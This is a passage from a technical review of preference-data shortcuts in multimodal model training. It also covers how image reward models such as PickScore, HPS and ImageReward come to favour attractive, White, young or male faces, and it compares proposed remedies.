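An earlier way of using such pictures also leaves no clue in the text. It trains the model to score the same prompt higher with the better picture than with the worse one. With 50,000 examples, it reached only 53.0%, compared with 63.1% for the new format. Removing the shortcut is therefore not enough if the training task differs too much from judging answers.

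### Changing the data and the loss together

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, created rejected answers by hiding part of the input so that LLaVA-1.5-7B had to guess. They had it answer from the question alone and from the image alone, and the image-only answers included irrelevant details. They added both kinds of answer to RLAIF-V, an existing preference dataset.

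Some of these guesses are right. Asked about a bear's colour without seeing the picture, a model may say "brown", and the bear may be brown. DPO would then push the model away from a correct answer. To limit this, they replaced DPO's loss on the new pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad p=\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

with $q$ between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss, $-\log p$. At $q=1$, it is $1-p$. Compared with DPO, the new loss multiplies the gradient for each pair by $p^q$. If the model gives a pair's label a probability of only 0.1, a $q$ of 0.5 cuts that pair's pull to about a third. They set $q$ higher for batches in which the model barely distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, since a hand-checked sample suggested that these contain more lucky guesses.

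The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results. The first two columns are scores on VLind-Bench, which tests whether a model follows the image when the image conflicts with common sense or with what text alone makes likely. Higher is better in those two columns, and lower is better in the last.

| Training | Common-sense bias score | Language-prior score | Answers naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
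| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6% |
| DPO on RLAIF-V | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0% |
| mDPO on RLAIF-V | 0.3 | 0.4 | 35.3% |
| DPO with the added answers | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0% |
| Noise-aware loss with the added answers | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7% |

The added answers helped a little under DPO, and the new loss helped more. But some of the VLind-Bench scores are hard to interpret. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score of exactly zero before training may mean that it gave the same reply to every question, and mDPO's near-zero scores may have the same cause. With the full method, the 13-billion-parameter version improved only from 31.5 to 42.1 on one score and from 20.9 to 25.1 on the other.

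The added answers could also create a new shortcut. LLaVA-1.5-7B generated them without the image or the question, while the preferred answers come from RLAIF-V, so the two may differ in style. Training a text-only model on the pairs would reveal such a shortcut, as it did for POVID.

Comparing these remedies across papers is risky because the baselines differ so much. After DPO on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.14 on MMHal-Bench in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' tests and 2.68 in Chen and Li's, which is higher than the 2.39 that the first team got with mDPO. The loss-based methods are easier to apply to an existing dataset, but reweighting needs a second model during training, and LBR and LBP need text-only predictions for every example. Changing the data takes more work at the start, but developers can then train many models on the same dataset.

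Text-only shortcuts can also affect reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers instead of using preference pairs. *Same Reward, Different Skills* tested two models on ordinary questions from a dataset for this kind of training. Without the images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on questions with free-form answers, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. On a task designed to require the image, both scored zero without it. Training on the ordinary questions would therefore often reward answers produced without using the image.

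## Pick-a-Pic and HPD: image preferences that favour some faces and groups

In preference data for vision-language models, the wording of an answer often reveals its label. This can't happen in preference data for image generators, because raters compare pictures made from the same prompt. But the pictures differ in many ways that have little to do with quality or the prompt, including who is in them. If raters tend to choose the more attractive face, a reward model can learn to score such faces highly, and a generator tuned on those scores will produce more of them.

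### How people chose the pictures

Much of the public research relies on three datasets from 2023. For the first, *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app for generating images. Users typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chose again. Kirstain and colleagues found their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They argue that people who want a picture for themselves give more genuine preferences than paid workers, but they report nothing about the users' age, gender or country.

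Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) paid 57 contractors to rank pictures for the second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), described in *Human Preference Score v2*. Of these, 32 were women and 25 were men, and all but seven were aged 18 to 35. None had special training in art. Their instructions were to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to put a much better-looking picture first even if another matched the prompt more closely.

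To build ImageRewardDB, Xu, Liu and colleagues (*ImageReward*, 2023) hired annotators through a data-labelling company. Most of the annotators had at least a college education. They rated each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for that prompt. Inspectors then checked every annotation.

| Dataset | Raters | Main question | Prompts | Comparisons |
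|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | 4,375 app users | Which picture do you personally prefer? | 37,523 | 583,747 |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | Which looks better and fits the prompt? | about 108,000 | 798,090 |
| ImageRewardDB | Hired annotators | Which is best, after rating three qualities? | 8,878 | 136,892 |

The two datasets also differ in their prompts. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote whatever prompts they liked, and Wu and colleagues found that 35% of the dataset's examples came from prompts that appeared more than 50 times. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues took most prompts from an existing collection of user requests and had ChatGPT remove the style words, because about 15% of the originals named one artist, Greg Rutkowski.

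Pick-a-Pic is still in use. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains image generators on its first version, and *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs in the second.

### From choices to scores, and from scores to pictures

Kirstain and colleagues trained a reward model called PickScore on their data. It starts from CLIP, which turns a prompt $x$ and an image $y$ into two vectors, and the score is the inner product of these vectors multiplied by a learned constant $T$:

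$$s(x,y)=T\,E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)$$

Training adjusts CLIP's two encoders with the usual reward loss. On new pairs, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy. People who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%. Guessing scored 56.8%, above 50% because predictions involving ties could earn half a point. HPS v2, the reward model trained on HPD v2, also starts from CLIP, while ImageReward starts from BLIP, a captioning model.

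Developers use these scores in at least three ways:

- *Selecting.* The generator makes many pictures and the reward model picks one. When PickScore chose from 100, people preferred its choice to an ordinary output 71% of the time.
- *Tuning the generator.* Xu and colleagues let the generator remove most of the noise, predicted the final picture from a randomly chosen late step, and changed the generator's weights to raise that picture's score.
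- *Optimizing the noise.* A method called ReNO leaves the weights alone and changes the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which the generator $G$ starts. It searches for the noise whose picture gets the highest reward $R$:

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\,R\big(G(\varepsilon,x),x\big)$$

ReNO also includes a term that regularizes the noise. Because the prompt stays the same, any change in the person depicted comes from the optimization.

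Preference training of this kind is now common. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) checked the documentation of the 18 open-weight models on LMArena's image leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through some form of preference training, three had not, and the documentation did not make clear whether the other five had.

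### Do different raters want different pictures?

Raters often disagree about which image is better. On average, two annotators agreed on 78% of comparisons in HPD v2 and 65% in ImageRewardDB. In HPD v2, agreement ranged from 62% when the two image generators were about equally good to 93% when one was clearly worse.

These figures do not show whether groups of people have different tastes. Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each set of test images and published the annotators' gender, age and education, but they reported agreement by image generator, not by type of rater. Xu and colleagues compared the hired annotators with the researchers themselves. The annotators agreed with the researchers as often as with each other, 65.3% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other more often, 71.2% of the time, but the difference is smaller than the reported spread of 11 points.

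A standard reward model gives each picture one score for everybody, so it cannot represent any disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that chooses the younger of two faces 70% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that chooses it 40% of the time. The pooled data favour the younger face 64% of the time, so the reward model scores it higher. Optimizing for that score can then make the generator draw the younger face nearly every time, although a fifth of the raters belong to a group that usually chooses the older one.

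Stricter quality control may hide such disagreements. For much of its data, *HPSv3* (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and trained only on pairs with confidence above 95%. This removes careless labels, but it would also remove pairs on which two groups consistently differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead uses Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user IDs to fit separate preferences for 631 people. That can capture individual taste, but the IDs do not show which users belong to the same social group.

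### Attractive faces win even among real photographs

Most raters may share some preferences, and adding more raters would not remove these. Psychologists have long known that people attribute other good qualities to attractive people, and Mannering and colleagues tested whether this "halo effect" also applies to judgements of image quality.

Forty-seven participants ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. They believed every face was AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked by "fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, they all rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face seemed.

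The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws in generated images could not explain the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetics instruction (p = 0.0006). The difference in attractiveness between the higher- and lower-ranked photographs was larger under the aesthetics instruction (p = 0.028).

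These tests show that the pattern is unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure its size. Mannering and colleagues give a better idea of that with a simulation based on the same rankings. They matched less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones and calculated Elo ratings, which leaderboards use to rank image generators. The generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also smaller.

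Participants rated the faces for attractiveness after ranking them, so ranking a face first may have made it seem more attractive. Attractiveness ratings from people who had not ranked the faces would rule this out. The photographs may also have differed in lighting or sharpness, although none was labelled "blurry" in the dataset.

### The same preference in reward models and generated faces

To test the reward models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing a hat". They then measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the edit.

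The attribute "attractive" had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference-trained reward models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. It was not among the top five attributes for CLIP without preference training.

Editing a face to look more "attractive" may also make it younger, smoother or better lit. PickScore's next strongest correlations were with "young" and "oval face", so the models may be rewarding a group of related features. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in two datasets, which is weaker than in the editing test. The labels therefore account for about 12% of the variation in scores.

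Mannering and colleagues then used the reward models to change generated faces. They trained a separate model to predict attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. When they prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face", the average predicted attractiveness was 0.15. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1, it was 0.87, so optimization had overridden the prompt. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69. Tuning the weights of two other generators over three rounds also made their faces more attractive.

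The faces also became younger and more feminine. In a run with 300 images, an automatic classifier found that 61 faces had changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. The attractiveness predictor learned from labels that may favour young women, so we cannot use it to tell whether the reward model favours attractiveness in general or youth and femininity in particular.

The study finds the same preference in raters, reward models and generated faces, so the models probably inherited it from human raters. The editing test with CLIP supports this, since the strong link with attractiveness appears only in models trained on preferences. However, the study does not trace the preference from one set of raters to the generated images, because its 47 participants did not label Pick-a-Pic or HPD.

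### Optimizing the score changes race and adds nudity

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to test whether reward models also change a person's apparent race or gender. Image generators tend to draw few types of people when the prompt leaves race and gender open, so the researchers first needed varied starting images. For each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, they searched for noise that would produce a matching person from a prompt naming only the occupation, such as an Asian woman from "photo of a doctor". They then optimized each image for the reward, still without mentioning race or gender.

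To label the people in the before and after pictures, the researchers compared each picture with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. CLIP turned the pictures into vectors, and each generated person got the label of the group with the closest average vector.

With HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the images first labelled Black ended up labelled White. Across all non-White groups, 89.2% of images changed to White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images first labelled White nearly always kept that label. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women to men.

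Unstable starting points could also explain the change. The researchers had to search for noise that made the generator draw people it would not usually draw, so almost any further change might send it back to its default. To check this, they also ran the optimization to make the scores as low as possible. The non-White people then mostly stayed non-White, so instability alone cannot explain the change.

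The automatic labels are a bigger concern. CLIP helped to find the starting noise and labelled the results, and HPS is a tuned version of CLIP. Optimization could therefore move a picture towards what CLIP represents as White without a person seeing as large a change. ImageReward is less exposed to this problem because it starts from BLIP, but it produced almost as large a shift. Having people label a sample of the pictures would show how much of the shift is visible.

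In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that did specify the person, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They used an automatic classifier to flag pictures with sexual or otherwise unsafe content. Optimizing with PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of visible skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

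The source of Pick-a-Pic's prompts may explain why PickScore had the largest effect. Pick-a-Pic's users requested pictures for their own enjoyment, and Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some sexual content got past their filters. By contrast, Wu and colleagues filtered HPD's prompts twice, and ImageRewardDB's annotators rated images for harmlessness. Retraining PickScore after filtering its data more strictly would test this explanation.

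As a neutral baseline, Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized a score that uses no training data and depends only on how much fine detail a picture contains. The paper's main text describes this score as encouraging fine detail, but the appendix describes it as discouraging fine detail. The direction could affect the baseline results, since less detail may mean smoother skin and plainer clothes. The percentages above are total changes, without the baseline's change subtracted.

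The researchers also scored existing sets of pictures that showed similar people of different races and genders. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for negative words such as "dishonest". When the prompt named an occupation, scores tended to be higher for whichever gender was more common in that job in the United States.

### From preference labels to tuned video generators

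In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and ethnicity bias from the preference data through the reward models to video generators, using 42 everyday actions such as baking, reading and running.

Cai and colleagues first looked for pairs of images in which one showed a man and the other a woman. In HPD v2, raters preferred the man for 18 of 26 actions. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the woman for 11 of 18, a split that could easily be chance. The researchers also report a strong preference for White people, with shares of 43% in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But these percentages may mostly reflect who was in the pictures, because a rater choosing between images of two White people will pick a White person regardless of taste.

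Next, they generated pictures of men and women doing the same things and scored them with a prompt that said only "person". CLIP scored women higher by 0.07 standard deviations. HPSv2.0 scored men higher by 0.60, a clear change from CLIP. PickScore and HPSv2.1 scored women higher by 0.12 and 0.10, but neither differed significantly from CLIP, so their slightly higher scores for women may come from the pretrained model.

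Cai and colleagues then tuned a video generator with each reward model. Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos by majority vote. In a check of 400 videos, these labels matched the human majority 99% of the time for gender and 83% of the time for ethnicity.

The table shows the results, including those for two reward models that Cai and colleagues trained. The second column gives the score for men minus the score for women, in standard deviations. The last two columns give the published measures converted to percentages.

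| Reward model used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Videos showing men | Videos showing White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% | – |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% | – |

Cai and colleagues report how far each group is from an equal share, which they define as one seventh. However, some of their scores are lower than this definition allows, and the scores add up to zero when only the groups that appeared in the videos are counted. They therefore seem to have used an equal share among those groups, and the percentages in the table assume this. If so, the share of White people hardly changed after tuning with HPSv2.0, and their published score fell from 0.64 to 0.37 mainly because the number of groups that appeared fell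 from four to two.

The last two rows are the best evidence that preference labels can change the output. Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs in which a man and a woman of the same ethnicity did the same thing. They labelled the man as preferred in every pair in one version of the data, and the woman in the other. They fine-tuned CLIP into a reward model on each version, along with some HPD v2 pairs, and used each reward model to tune the same video generator. Only the gender labels differed, but the share of videos showing men was 98% in one case and 65% in the other.

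This experiment shows that labels can shift the gender balance of generated images, but it doesn't measure how much the labels in HPD or Pick-a-Pic did so, because real preference data are much less one-sided. The size of the shift is also hard to predict from the reward model's average scores for women and men. HPSv2.1 barely favoured women, yet it reduced the share of men more than the model trained to prefer women in every pair did. One possible reason, based on Mannering and colleagues' results, is that HPSv2.1 rewards youthful, conventionally attractive faces, which could push a generator towards women even if women don't score much higher on average.

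The effect also depends on the rest of the training. T2V-Turbo, a video generator tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, showed men in 92% of videos, up from 88% for its base model.

### Raters, pictures or the pretrained model?

Raters are the most likely source of the preference for attractive faces. Participants showed this preference when choosing between real photographs, and it was not among CLIP's strongest tendencies. The evidence suggests that HPSv2.0's preference for men comes from the HPD v2 data, because CLIP slightly favoured women. But that preference could reflect either the raters' taste or the pictures they saw. The image generators may have drawn men better than women in scenes of certain activities, in which case raters would have been right to prefer the pictures of men.

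Preference data can favour some faces even when no rater does, because of the pictures raters are shown. Suppose an image generator draws young, symmetrical faces with fewer flaws because its pretraining data contained more of them. Raters who care only about flaws will choose those faces, and the reward model may learn to reward youth and symmetry instead of the absence of flaws. Having raters compare people of different groups in pictures of equal quality would help to separate a preference for certain faces from a preference for fewer flaws.

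The pretrained model contributes to the racial shift, since optimizing with CLIP alone changed 36% of non-White people to White. The much higher figure for HPS suggests that preference training added to this, but the optimization settings also differed between reward models. ImageReward is built on BLIP instead of CLIP, so its shift must have another source. BLIP could have a similar tendency from its own web data, and testing it without preference training would help show whether it does.

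Findings also differ on whether HPS favours White people at all. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people first, while Cai and colleagues found that both HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 scored them lower, relative to other groups, than CLIP did. The first study used sets of matched faces and occupational scenes, and the second used generated scenes of everyday actions. A reward model's racial preference may therefore depend on the kind of picture, so a single overall figure for its bias could be misleading.

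### Comparing the remedies

Changing the instructions is easy, but it probably removes only a small part of the attractiveness effect. In the Elo simulation with less attractive real faces, the attractive generated faces led by 131 points when participants judged aesthetics and by 117 when they judged fidelity. Asking about fidelity also discards information that developers may want, since people care whether a picture is beautiful.

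ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageRewardDB's more detailed procedure, in which annotators rate several qualities before ranking, makes them focus on the image instead of the face. However, ImageReward also differs from the other models in its pretrained base and training images, so the procedure may not be the reason. Even if the procedure did reduce the bias towards attractiveness, ImageReward still changed most non-White people to White.

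More raters and stricter screening reduce random errors, but they don't remove a preference that most people share. *HPSv3* had annotators pass a test based on the judgements of 20 professional artists, and the resulting model still scored attractive faces higher.

Another option is to correct the scores afterwards. Mannering and colleagues predict the attractiveness $A$ of each face and adjust the original score $S$ to

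$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

Mannering and colleagues choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ so that $\hat S$ carries as little information about $A$ as possible while staying close to $S$. Across four reward models and five image generators, the correlation between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. The correction is quick, and developers can apply it to an existing reward model. But it depends on an attractiveness predictor that was right 81% of the time on a yes-or-no version of the task, and a generator optimized against the corrected score might learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. They tested the correction on finished pictures and did not use it to train a generator. Developers would also need to turn it off when a prompt asks for an attractive face.

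Cai and colleagues propose changing the preference data to counteract the generator's existing bias. They argue that a neutral reward model would not correct a generator that mostly draws men, so they used the one that favours women. This reduced the share of videos showing men from 90% to 65%. But the right mix of labels depends on the generator. If a generator already drew equal numbers of men and women, the same reward model could make it draw mostly women, so developers would have to measure the output again each time they changed the base model.
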